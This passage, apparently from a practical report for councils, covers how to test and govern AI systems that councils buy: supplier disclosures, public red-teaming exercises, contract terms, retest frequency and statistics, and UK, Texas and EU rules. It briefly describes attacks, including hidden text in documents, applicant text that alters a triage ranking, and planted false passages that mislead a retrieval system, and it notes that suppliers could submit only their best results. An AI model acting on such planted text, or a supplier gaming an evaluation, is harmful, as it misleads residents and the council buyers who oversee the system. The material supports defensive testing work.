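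The suppliers also produced their notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. A supplier could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, and the statement would still have been true. A council buying a transcription tool for social workers could avoid this by running the software itself on recordings the supplier has never heard.

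### What suppliers disclose when buyers ask

In 2023 San José's privacy staff found suppliers hesitant to explain how their products used data, and staff in other public agencies had the same complaint. They formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has members in about 900 agencies. Its best-known tool is a questionnaire for suppliers, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. Suppliers have to state the data and conditions they used to test the system and how well it performed. They also have to say whether customers can stay on an old model when a new one arrives, and whether an independent party has studied the system's accuracy or bias.

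For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public agencies. Suppliers explained the purpose of their products well, but 21 of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without a number. Other FactSheets gave a score, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat them or compare two products. On training data, 22 of the 39 FactSheets received the lowest of three possible scores.

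The coalition posts completed FactSheets in a searchable public registry. The interviews suggest that suppliers treated them partly as advertisements, and also worried about legal risk and about competitors reading their answers. The coalition checks FactSheets for completeness but not accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues, who volunteered with the coalition during their research, conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. One agency official described a supplier that answered more openly once it trusted that the questions were not a trap.

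The gaps in a FactSheet are useful to a council because they show what to ask the supplier. If a supplier writes only "high accuracy", the council can ask for the test questions, the grading rules and the number of errors. A supplier that cannot provide these even in private either has not done the test or does not want a customer to see it. In either case, the council has good reason to test the product independently before buying it.

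Certificates do not fill this gap. Many buyers look for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. It can be good evidence that a supplier of AI scribes controls who sees the recordings, but it does not show whether the software writes down the right drug. In Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved suppliers had not submitted a SOC report or an equivalent certificate. When evaluators did receive SOC 2 reports, they checked whether the reports had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether the reports covered the risks of AI.

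### Staff and shared teams

The Local Government Association's 2025 survey suggested that many councils lack people who could ask those questions. Larger governments have the same problem. By August 2025, only 1,800 of the Ontario government's 55,000 staff had completed its course on using AI responsibly, which is a much more basic skill than testing it.

San José relies on existing staff. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that the city's Digital Privacy Office grades the risk of every AI purchase a department proposes and approves low-risk ones without further review. For a high-risk system, the office conducts an impact assessment and requires the supplier to complete a FactSheet. Security and privacy staff then review the answers, and testing and monitoring follow. The office has no budget line of its own, but San José may find capable staff more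 easily than most cities because it is in Silicon Valley.

Smaller governments can pool their work. In July 2026 the technology company CAI (2026) announced a shared evaluation platform that it had built with the New York State Association of Counties. Users in 32 of the state's 62 counties had joined, and they had completed 20 evaluations, an average of one for each of the 20 tools on the platform. A county that looks up a tool is therefore likely to find the judgement of only one colleague elsewhere, which is better than a sales presentation but leaves the county without a second evaluation to compare it with.

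Other shared help is mostly documents. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) has a step-by-step review process and a procedure for inviting bids. The Center for Internet Security's *AI Playbooks for SLTT Cybersecurity Leaders* has worksheets and sample policies for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States. GovRAMP, which reviews the security of cloud products sold to governments, publishes the *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026), a standard form on which suppliers describe their AI functions and use of data. Such forms save a council from writing its own questions, but the supplier still provides the answers, so the addendum could have the same weakness as the FactSheet.

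The main thing small councils lack is a team to run the tests for them. If ten councils use the same planning assistant, one team could attack a single test copy and report to all ten. Each council would then only have to check its own documents, permissions and local rules. If an independent firm charged £40,000 and the councils split the fee equally, each would pay £4,000, which could make the difference between a proper test and none.

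If a shared testing team misses a weakness, all ten councils miss it, and each may feel reassured that the others are using the product too. Councils can reduce this risk by changing the team from time to time or by having one council repeat a sample of the tests.

### Residents as testers

Organisers have tried opening AI red teaming to the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024, all run with the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

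The first was part of Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a pilot programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They worked online in September and October, trying to make three language models fail in set scenarios. For example, they might try to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant to make factual errors, or a film and television guide to reveal the ending.

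The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a three-day exercise in October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Four owners of AI models had volunteered their systems, which were built into office software. Two teams tried to produce failures in six categories of risk taken from a NIST framework. They also judged whether the framework was useful to testers, which it would be sensible for a council to check before adopting an outside list of harms.

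The Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise on cultural bias in nine countries and languages, partly online and partly in person. The exercise produced data for new automated tests, so the participants' work could still be useful afterwards.

Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisers, argue that these three exercises delivered meaningful results and that most governments could copy them. Their paper is much stronger on design than on results, because it gives no count of the failures found in any of the exercises. It also doesn't compare the public's findings with those of a professional team testing the same systems, which a council would need before paying for a public event. The exercises do show that hundreds of people will sign up to test AI, and that an open online round can identify skilled testers for harder work.

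A more basic objection to public red teaming concerns what the public gets out of it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on interviews with 26 people and observation of three public red-teaming events. The researchers ask whose interests such tests protect, who decides what counts as a problem, and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Participants at these events could evaluate only systems that a company had already built, and had no say in whether the systems should be built or what they should do. The researchers still see value in the events as public education, because participants learn how AI fails.

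A council can meet this objection more easily than an AI company can, because it can involve residents before it buys anything. For example, ten people who have applied for a hardship payment could spend an afternoon listing the mistakes that would hurt them most, and the council could include these in its invitation to bidders. After the purchase, the same people could test the AI assistant with questions in their own words. The council should pay them, tell them afterwards what it changed, and recruit people who rarely volunteer, such as those who speak little English. Inviting residents only to a launch event would use their labour and generate publicity without giving them any influence.

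Residents cannot replace technical testers. They would probably notice that a letter is confusing or insulting long before a security specialist did, but they are unlikely to find hidden text in a planning statement or a fault in an AI assistant's permissions.

### How to divide the work

The division of testing work proposed below is for systems that could seriously affect residents. A tool that corrects grammar in internal memos needs far less testing.

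| Task | Small council | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the basic product | The supplier, with evidence the council can inspect | The supplier, with city staff repeating a sample |
| Attacks through local documents and permissions | A regional team, or a firm that several councils hire together | An in-house team, plus an independent firm for the riskiest systems |
| Accuracy on local rules | Staff who run the service | Staff who run the service, with analysts who choose the sample and check the grading |
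| Unequal treatment and confusing answers | Residents and local charities, using a shared test plan | Residents and local charities, with in-house analysts |
| Decision to launch | A senior officer outside the project | A panel that does not report to the department buying the system |
| Later check of the evidence | The council's internal or external auditor | The city auditor, who also reruns some tests |

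A small council should use its own staff to test the things they know best. A benefits officer can spot a wrong savings limit in seconds, whereas an outside firm would have to look it up. Attacking an AI agent takes skills that the council might need for only two weeks a year, so it makes sense to share or hire them. If the council cannot find anyone to test a high-risk system, it should delay the purchase or buy a version with fewer permissions.

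A large city has enough AI systems to employ a few testing specialists full-time. They will learn how the city's software fits together, and they can retest repairs quickly because they don't need a new contract each time. But they may come to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built or bought the system. In the MyCity dispute, the agency that ran the chatbot also graded its answers. An in-house team should therefore report to someone who will not be embarrassed by a bad result, and an outsider should occasionally test the same system without seeing the team's findings.

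Auditors should not be the main testers in either case, because they may publish their findings years after a contract begins. The supplier's reports on Ontario's identity service dated from 2022 and 2023, but the public did not learn of the reports' weaknesses until May 2026. Auditors are still valuable because they can see records that others can't and can publish findings that a department would rather not disclose.

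### What the buyer needs in the contract

A council has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 5.3% of the provisions dealt with transparency, including audit rights, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, including bias tests. Since 2.4% is about 90 provisions, more than half of the contracts had none on fairness or accountability. The percentages alone make the contracts look worse than they are, because a contract can have one excellent audit clause among 20 routine ones.

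The buyer should ask for test evidence in a form it can check. Model clauses from the European Commission (2025) require the supplier to test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds agreed beforehand, and to hand over the records by delivery. Without this agreement, a supplier can choose the measure on which its product happened to do well. In Ontario's case, the buyer could have specified a minimum number of people from each demographic group. A council can also demand that the supplier report the version tested, the test date, every failure and the sample size.

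Permission to test should cover the council, anyone it hires and its auditor. The City of Everett, in Washington State, has a contract with the supplier Govstream that includes *AI Supplemental Terms*, which let the city observe or audit relevant work to confirm that the supplier is complying. Reading a supplier's documents is different from attacking its software, so a council that wants to do both should write both into the contract, along with access to a test copy and the supplier's promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the agreed rules. Where the product runs on another company's model, the supplier should get that company's permission too.

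Suppliers have to give notice of new features as well as new models. Model clauses from the Washington State Department of Enterprise Services (2025) require suppliers to give written notice if a service starts to include generative AI that they have not reported, even if it comes from a subcontractor. Notice on the day of the change would leave no time for a test, so the council could ask for 30 days to run its regression set on the new version while the old one stays in service. Urgent security repairs would need an exception, since a delay could leave a known weakness open.

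Everett's supplier must promptly report any behaviour that breaks the AI terms. The *Artificial Intelligence Terms Annex* of WMATA, the transit authority for the Washington, D.C., area, similarly requires prompt notice of material risks, as well as tests before release and routine tests afterwards. A council and its supplier could disagree about what "promptly" means while a system is leaking records, so the council should set deadlines by severity. For example, the supplier might have to disable a dangerous function within 24 hours, repair it within 30 days and pay for the retest. Disabling the function comes first because some weaknesses in language models may not be fully repairable.

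The right to leave a contract makes its other terms enforceable. Washington State's clauses let an agency end a contract that presents an unacceptable level of risk, and Everett's treat any failure to follow the AI terms as a material breach. A council also needs its data, logs and test results in a form that another supplier can use, or leaving will be too expensive for the council to threaten it credibly. Contracts in one national dataset ran for an average of seven years. Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts, which a government should renew only after the system has passed its tests.

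Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Neither the contract for that system nor the one for its replacement had meaningful terms on independent performance audits. An audit clause might have exposed the errors sooner, but only if the state had used it. Ontario's ministry already had the evidence it needed to question its supplier.

The GovAI Coalition offers a template vendor agreement to go with the FactSheet. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the original version as a legal addendum that obliges the supplier to keep its FactSheet accurate. This lets the council enforce claims that would otherwise be only marketing. But a supplier could meet the obligation with an empty FactSheet, so the council should refuse to sign until the answers on testing contain numbers. The coalition listed the agreement among its updated templates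 in an August 2025 presentation, and councils should use the latest version.

A small council may not have the power to insist on all this. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands about transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or end them, and that even a strict contract does not guarantee protection from risk. For an off-the-shelf product, it suggests comparing the supplier's standard terms with the council's needs. The council can then concentrate on the worst gaps. Permission to test and the right to leave the contract are probably the two most important terms to secure, because a council with both can find out for itself most of what else it needs to know.

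Joint purchasing gives small buyers more bargaining power. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in the same national dataset came through one shared purchasing programme, in which a lead state negotiates terms that others adopt, so a good testing clause could reach dozens of governments at once. If the lead state leaves that clause out, the other governments' contracts lack it too. Councils should therefore read a shared contract before joining it, even though joining is meant to save time.

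### Who owns the results, and who may see them

The council should own the test questions, logs, grades and findings, even if a supplier or an outside firm produced them. Otherwise it may lose its regression set when it changes supplier. It also needs the right to share this material with its auditor and with other councils that use the product. Within the council, the manager of the affected service should be responsible for each finding, because they can weigh the harm to residents and have the authority to switch something off. The supplier can dispute a severity rating but should not set it, and nobody should be able to close a finding about their own work without an independent retest.

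Publishing test results helps residents judge whether to trust an assistant, which they can't do if the council tells them only that it passed. Other councils can avoid buying a system with the same fault or paying for the same test, and suppliers have more reason to fix faults when future customers can see the results. Outsiders can also catch mistakes in the test, such as a sample of 214 people that was too small.

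The obvious objection to publishing weaknesses is that it helps attackers, particularly when many councils use the same product and some have not repaired it. Publication can also make the evidence worse. The suppliers whom Kuehnert and colleagues studied left out much of what a buyer needed when they wrote for a public registry. Council staff may likewise choose easy tests if they expect the local newspaper to report every failure. A council that tests thoroughly will also have more faults to report than one that never tests, so a careless reader could conclude that its systems are worse.

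The law firm Jones Walker's *AI in City Hall* (2026) explains that AI prompts, outputs and logs may count as public records under Florida law, depending on their content and use, although whether the agency must disclose them is a separate question. A red team's logs contain working attacks, so a council should ask its lawyers which exemptions from disclosure apply before testing begins.

The restricted and public versions of the report suggested earlier are probably still best. There should also be a third version for other councils that use the product, with enough detail for them to check their own systems. The public version should also name the testers and whoever paid them, and list any weaknesses not yet fixed. The council could delay publishing serious weaknesses until they are fixed, but it should agree a final publication date with the supplier in advance, perhaps 90 days after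 the finding. Otherwise, a supplier could keep a fault secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

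## How often should tests be run, and what do the rules require?

A test result applies to one version of a system at one time. A council might approve its planning assistant in April, and by June the supplier may have replaced the model, staff may have added 50 pages of policy, and residents may be asking about a new charge. Testers call changes like these drift if the changes make earlier results unreliable. As well as testing before launch, a council can check for drift at fixed intervals, after each change it knows about, or continuously by monitoring the live system.

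### How long a fault lasts

Testing a system before launch, and testing a new version before it replaces the old one, can find faults before they reach residents. It also makes the cause of a fault easier to find, because the tester knows what has just changed. But this works only if somebody tells the tester about the change. Tests at fixed intervals can catch an update the supplier never mentioned, or a new national benefit rate that left the council's own page out of date.

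Testing at fixed intervals can leave faults undetected until the next test. If faults arise at random times and only a quarterly test finds them, each goes undetected for an average of about six and a half weeks, half the interval. With a yearly test, the average is 26 weeks. Repairs add to the time a fault lasts. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 questions a year, the number Van Buren County expected for its chatbot, Marty, and its accuracy drops from 95% to 90%. On average, it will give about 60 extra wrong answers before a quarterly test detects the drop, or about 250 before a yearly test does.

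These figures assume that the test always detects the fault. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, some faults go undetected for another quarter or more, and the average for quarterly testing rises to nearly ten weeks.

Continuous monitoring can cut the delay to hours for some faults. Software can raise an alarm when an assistant suddenly refuses more questions, stops retrieving a page it used to rely on or draws more complaints. None of these signs shows whether a fluent answer is right. An automated nightly test of 50 questions with known answers would partly fill this gap. It would catch a broken search by morning, but a small drop in accuracy would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

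### How many questions a retest needs

To check whether an update has made an assistant worse, a council must compare two scores, which takes more questions than estimating one. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430 questions per version, calculated as (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an update that changes nothing will cause a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a fall of this size four times in five.

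With only 100 questions per version, the council would detect the same fall about a quarter of the time. To detect a fall from 95% to 93%, it would need about 2,200 questions per version.

A council can save work by asking the old and new versions of a system the same questions and looking at those where the results differ. If an update makes 6% of the answers wrong that were right before and corrects 1%, about 220 questions are enough to detect the drop in accuracy.

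Very frequent comparisons can produce false alarms. If a council ran 52 independent weekly comparisons at the 5% significance level, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. A dip in one week's results is therefore a good reason to run a fuller test, but usually not to switch a service off.

### The UK's four tiers

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (version 1.0, May 2026), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), sets out a detailed scheme for deciding how much to test and when. It is a reference operating model, a template for how public bodies should approve, test and run AI services. The model sorts AI uses into four risk tiers and sets minimum standards, called floors, for each. A service that falls below a floor has to pause.

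| Tier | Typical uses | Testing | Correct answers, at least | Accuracy gap between groups, at most | Unsupported claims, at most | Correct refusals, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Internal lookups, low-stakes summaries | Basic tests outside the live service, usage logs, light privacy and security checks | 70% | 15 points | 10% | 80% |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | Wider tests, a check for bias, a light red-team exercise, drift alerts | 85% | 10 points | 5% | 90% |
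| R3, high | Benefits triage, advice with real consequences | Formal validation with expert panels, a comprehensive red-team exercise, human oversight | 92% | 5 points | 2% | 95% |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, services for vulnerable people | Independent assurance, external audit, gradual release with an off switch, quarterly re-certification | 95% | 3 points | 1% | 98% |

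Before launch, a service goes through a pilot, a trial with a few users under controlled conditions and a wider trial. After each, the team must decide whether to proceed. Before the wider trial, it must have a plan for returning to the old version, and it must rehearse that plan before going live.

The operating model is inconsistent about how often R3 systems must be re-certified. Its list of tiers requires quarterly re-certification only at R4, but its evidence for live services includes a quarterly record for both R3 and R4. CDDO lists benefits triage as an example of an R3 use, so a team running one of these systems can't tell whether it must re-certify every quarter. The team may also be unsure of the tier, because R4 includes vulnerable groups and statutory functions, and benefit systems often involve both. The stricter reading is safer, since faults would last four times as long on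 average with yearly tests as with quarterly ones.

### Updates and pauses

CDDO also requires checks after five kinds of update, although one sentence refers to four.

| Update | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or settings | A colleague reviews and logs them | Review and regression set | A change board approves, then a few users get the update first | The same, plus a rehearsed return to the old version |
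| Retraining | Compare with earlier results | Rerun the evaluation | Full revalidation with expert review | Independent revalidation |
| New version of the body's own model | Number and log it | Rerun the evaluation | Release to 5% of users, then 25%, then all | Quarterly re-certification "supersedes" |
| Supplier changes its model | Tell the owner | Regression set and bias check | Pause and revalidate | Stop until a senior owner signs off |
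| Change to the knowledge base | Spot check | Compare unsupported claims with earlier results | Expert panel and factual tests | Expert and independent tests, with a check of citations |

Read literally, the R4 rule for a body's own model could let a new version run for up to three months before its next certification, whereas even an R3 service would have to release it gradually. CDDO presumably means that the new version should wait for certification, but the wording is ambiguous.

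The rule is stricter when a supplier changes its model, and the service should normally pause until the team has revalidated it. This makes sense for a benefits system, because officers can go back to reading applications in order of arrival. A pause would be harder to justify for emergency call transcription if dispatchers had come to depend on it, since losing the service could do harm. If the contract requires advance notice of model changes, the team can revalidate the new model before it goes live and avoid the pause.

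Other events that should lead a team to pause include any incident of the highest severity, a publicly listed security flaw in software the model depends on, an accuracy gap between groups that widens over two monitoring cycles, and a drift alert that continues for more than one cycle without action. CDDO does not define a cycle. If it lasts a quarter, the accuracy gap could widen for six months before the service had to pause.

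### What the floors leave out

Fixed pass marks help councils that have no statistician, and setting them before launch stops a team from choosing one after seeing the score. However, the score depends on how hard the questions are. Westminster's personnel assistant, which scored 88.4% on a specialist's own questions, would pass at R2 and fail at R3. In Liu and colleagues' test, people with a search engine averaged 92.7% on much harder questions, and they would fail at R4.

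Accuracy is the wrong measure for triage because a system that never marks an application as urgent can still meet the minimum accuracy for every tier. CDDO warns that accuracy is more than a single number, so it sets three other measures. None of them directly counts missed urgent cases, so a council has to add that measure itself.

Small samples make the strictest floors hard to apply. Suppose an R4 assistant is exactly 95% accurate for each of two groups, and testers use a separate set of 200 questions for each. Chance alone will produce a gap of more than three percentage points about one time in seven, and the service would have to pause unnecessarily. The R4 accuracy floor is also ambiguous. It requires 95% "with CI reported", meaning a confidence interval, but doesn't specify whether the lower end of that interval must reach 95%. If it must, a score of 190 out of 200 would fail, even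 though the score itself is 95%.

### Does the UK scheme bind councils?

CDDO writes in its operating model that every AI service in the UK public sector "must" meet seven commitments, including a named owner, impact assessments and a monitoring plan. This doesn't appear to bind councils, although they are part of the public sector. The operating model is labelled "Reference release", cites no law that would make it binding, and addresses departments without ever mentioning councils. Only an AI Governance Board can relax its minimum requirements, and R4 services need the attention of a minister, which a council doesn't have. It also requires services at R2 and above to have an entry under the transparency standard, which the government only recommends to councils.

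A council should therefore treat the scheme as guidance. It can adopt the parts it finds useful or write them into a contract. The Equality Act 2010 and data protection law do bind British councils. They require councils to assess some risks, but they don't set a minimum accuracy for AI or a required interval between tests.

### Texas

No single federal statute governs how American public bodies use AI, according to Jones Walker, and the rules in Maryland, Connecticut, Kentucky, California and Washington apply mainly to state agencies. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs federal challenges to some state AI laws but does not itself override them.

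Two Texas laws apply directly to local governments. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires these governments to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It also restricts social scoring and some uses of biometric identification.

In S.B. No. 1964, the Texas Legislature told the state's Department of Information Resources to write minimum standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are those that could decide access to a government service. Local governments must adopt the standards. The standards must require a documented assessment of a system's security risks, performance measures and transparency before deployment and with each material change to the system, its data or its intended use. The law does not define "material", though a supplier's switch to a different model ought to count.

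A council could meet this duty to assess without testing the system, for example by copying a supplier's claim of 95% accuracy into the assessment. The enforcement provisions are also weaker for local bodies, because state agencies and vendors must report violations to the attorney general but local governments do not have to.

The Texas State University System's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Policy* (2026) shows how one public body, though not a council, turned the rules into procedures. Each institution appoints an AI risk officer who can refuse to let a heightened-scrutiny system go live. Staff must write down how they will monitor accuracy and harm, and how often, but the policy sets no minimum frequency. It also lets a supplier carry out the impact assessment for its own product. (S.B. No. 1964 requires these impact assessments only from state agencies and their vendors,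 so a Texas city has no such duty under it.)

The Texas standards might not apply to a benefits-triage system, because the law exempts preparatory tasks. A city could argue that sorting applications is preparatory, since an officer makes the decision later. That argument is weak if an emergency fund can run out before the officer has reviewed every application, because the sorting order then determines who gets paid. The city would do better to base its testing on that potential harm than on the system's legal category.

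### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the EU postponed them on 29 June. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The Article 50 duty to disclose AI interactions took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

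The provider, usually the company that developed the system, is responsible for most of the testing. A council that uses the system is a deployer. Under Article 26 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, a deployer must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. None of these duties requires a council to run an accuracy test every quarter or year.

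A council can also take on the provider's duties. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, this happens when a deployer puts its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifies it or uses it for a high-risk purpose. A city that used a general office assistant to sort benefit claims might then have to do the provider's testing itself. The Act exempts preparatory tasks, much as Texas does, but not systems that profile people, so the exemption probably would not cover a tool that ranks claimants by their personal circumstances.

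The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* cites the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who thought the original August deadline practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the delay has only bought the EU time. A council signing a multi-year contract now should expect the duties to take effect before the contract ends. The 2024 text gave public authorities' existing high-risk systems until August 2030 to comply, so a council with an older system should check which date applies to it.

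### Austin's yearly audit

Cities can set their own rules. Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20250424-055* (2025) directs the city manager to monitor AI systems regularly, using performance measures, and to audit the city's use of AI every year. Each audit must produce a public report on what the systems do, what data they use and any risks of bias or misuse the auditors have identified. If a tool shows discriminatory bias that breaches the city's guidelines, staff should suspend it immediately until it is fixed.

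The resolution is an instruction to the city's own manager and sets no penalty for missing an audit. It also doesn't specify what an audit must contain, so a governance audit like the City of Fort Worth's might satisfy it without measuring any error rates.

In December 2025, Austin's chief information officer reported that staff still had to research monitoring tools and measures, and planned to set up a registry of AI systems (Laake, 2025, *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055*). Staff promised to publish any audit findings that were not confidential but reported no completed audit, though the first year was not yet over. Laake also expected compliance with the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act to fulfil most of the resolution. That seems doubtful for testing, because the memo's summary of the Act covers disclosure, banned uses and penalties,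 but not yearly audits or performance monitoring.

The table separates the duties that people often group together as "AI testing requirements".

| Rule | Test | Assess | Disclose | Keep records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas S.B. No. 1964, heightened-scrutiny systems | No test specified | Before deployment and at each material change | Standard notice to the public | Written assessment, and a review that the state can request |
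| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Mainly the provider's job, while the deployer monitors | Effects on fundamental rights before first use | Tell the people affected and register the use | Logs for at least six months |
| Austin's resolution | Regular monitoring with performance measures | Risk assessments, including effects on staff | Yearly public audit report | None specified, though staff plan a registry |

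### New York City three years after an audit

New York City shows that a government can meet a reporting duty without knowing how well its AI systems work. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, a separate office from the city comptroller that audited MyCity, found that city agencies had to report some uses of AI every year but had no rules on how to use it. The state auditors published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly implemented each of the three earlier recommendations. It had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, its data quality procedures or its arrangements for monitoring accuracy and bias.

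Some of the city's checks were optional. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the office conducted risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and relied on agencies to report their own tools. The inventory was incomplete, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns about an AI system.

The city replied that its latest annual report, which Local Law 35 requires, documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is consistent with the audit, because agencies required to list their tools can report more of them without measuring any tool's error rate. If a council wants tools tested, its rules have to require tests and specify who will run them.

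A newer law required the city to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate the risks of such tools and set up a complaints process. City Hall told City & State that the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing else about the office's work. The audit examined procedures, so it did not measure how many New Yorkers received a wrong answer or decision. Individual agencies may test more than the central office requires.

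### A timetable for two systems

Suppose a small council has two AI systems. One drafts letters and memos, which staff check before sending. The other reads 3,000 benefit applications a year and marks the urgent ones, about 2%, so officers read them first. CDDO puts drafting assistants in R2 rather than the lowest tier, so even this low-risk tool needs a brief red-team exercise. Under the timetable, the triage system counts as R3 but also gets the quarterly review.

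| When | Drafting tool | Benefits triage |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 100 typical tasks and half a day of attacks | 430 past applications, at least 150 of them urgent, and a red-team exercise shared with other councils |
| Continuously | Automatic alerts for faults and drift | The same, plus a record of every urgent application the system missed |
| Every week | No staff check | An officer reads ten applications ranked just below urgent, without seeing the system's label |
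| Every quarter | No fixed test | Rerun the 430 applications and the regression set of attacks |
| Every year | Repeat the launch tests | Replace 100 of the old applications, and have an outsider check the grading |
| Supplier changes the model | Rerun the 100 tasks | Test before the new version goes live, or pause |
| Benefit rules change | Check the template letters | Correct the answer key and retest before the new rules apply |
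| Pause if | Fewer than 85 tasks succeed, or personal data leaks | Accuracy drops below 92%, the system misses more than three of the 150 urgent applications, or an applicant's text can change the ranking |

The council has only about 60 urgent applications a year, so collecting 150 takes two and a half years of records or help from neighbouring councils. If the system finds all 150, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%.

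Officers eventually read every application, which gives the council evidence of missed cases with almost no extra work. However, an officer who sees a "not urgent" label may agree with it out of habit, so the weekly check hides the label. The check also focuses on applications ranked just below urgent, because a random sample would find too few missed cases. Even if the system missed a third of urgent cases, three months of checks on 130 random applications marked "not urgent" would have only about a 60% chance of including a missed case.

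### Can a small council afford it?

Small councils may lack the money and staff for this much testing. Assuming each drafting task takes three minutes to check, 100 tasks take five hours. Testing the drafting tool once a year and again after each of two supplier updates would take 15 hours, and half a day of attacks would bring the total to about 19 hours a year, most of it spent on checking.

For the triage system, two officers would each spend six minutes on each of the 430 applications, a total of 86 hours before launch. After that, the weekly reading takes 52 hours a year, the quarterly tests 40, two supplier updates 20 and the new applications 20. That makes 132 hours a year, or about £4,000 at £30 an hour, excluding any fee for the red team or the outsider.

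Testing once a year instead of every quarter would save only 30 of those hours, and faults that only this test can find would last an average of 26 weeks. Testing less often is therefore a poor way to save time. Most of the work goes into deciding the right answers and reading live cases, and councils that use the same product can share some of that work. For example, they could pool their urgent applications after removing personal details.

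The objection is stronger when the council compares the time testing takes with the time the system saves. If the system saves officers two minutes on each of 3,000 applications a year, it saves 100 hours, which is less than the testing takes. The council should then buy the system only if reaching urgent applicants sooner justifies the difference. A city with 30,000 applications would save 1,000 hours and need only slightly more testing.

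The lower-risk tools may be a bigger burden because there are so many of them. If a council had 26 tools like the drafting assistant, the number the City of Fort Worth's auditors listed for its heavier users, testing them on this timetable would take almost 500 hours a year. The council could instead approve three or four, bar staff from using the rest for council work, and spend some of the time saved on the benefits system.

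## How should findings change data validation?

Data validation means checking that data is correct, current, permitted and from a known source before a system relies on it. Adding such a check after a bad test result helps only if bad data caused the fault. If a council's AI assistant emailed a confidential file to a stranger because nobody had limited its use of email, checking the file more carefully would not stop it from happening again.

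### Finding the cause

The record of a finding has a field for its cause. To fill it in, testers change one part of the system at a time and repeat the test.

| Cause | What points to it | Who makes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The answer becomes right when testers replace the retrieved passages with correct ones | The page's owner, or whoever runs the search if it missed a correct page |
| Permissions | The assistant used a file or tool that its task did not need | The administrator of the connected system |
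| Model | The answer stays wrong when the model receives only the correct passage | The supplier |
| Interface | The stored reply is right, but the screen cuts off a condition or users misread it | The web team |
| Unsuitable use | Repairs elsewhere still leave a harm the council cannot accept | The senior officer who approved the use |

The service manager still owns the finding while others make the repair, because a page owner and a supplier may each blame the other.

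Testers also need to recreate the system as it was when it failed. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* warns that teams cannot reproduce faults without version control, so a council should keep dated copies of its knowledge base and the assistant's instructions, and record the model version. Testers should repeat each trial several times, since an assistant may give different answers to the same question, as MyCity did.

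Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, shows why it helps to separate search faults from reasoning faults. He tested 921 questions against a collection of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, adding one false passage for each question. In one version, the false passage contradicted the right answer, much as an outdated page would. The simplest design fetched the ten closest passages and gave them to the model, roughly as the Leeds chatbot does. It gave the false answer to 30.7% of the questions it had previously got right. Its search fetched the false passage for about 61.5% of questions, and when it did, the model gave the false answer 49.3% of the time. Someone who saw only the overall figure might overestimate how well the model resists false passages, because that figure includes questions for which the model never received one.

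Unsuitable uses are harder to diagnose because no single trial reveals them. Suppose residents ask an AI assistant whether officers will make an exception for them, and it keeps guessing. No page contains the answer, because an officer decides each case. Better data would not help, so the council should send those questions to a person.

### An outdated benefit threshold

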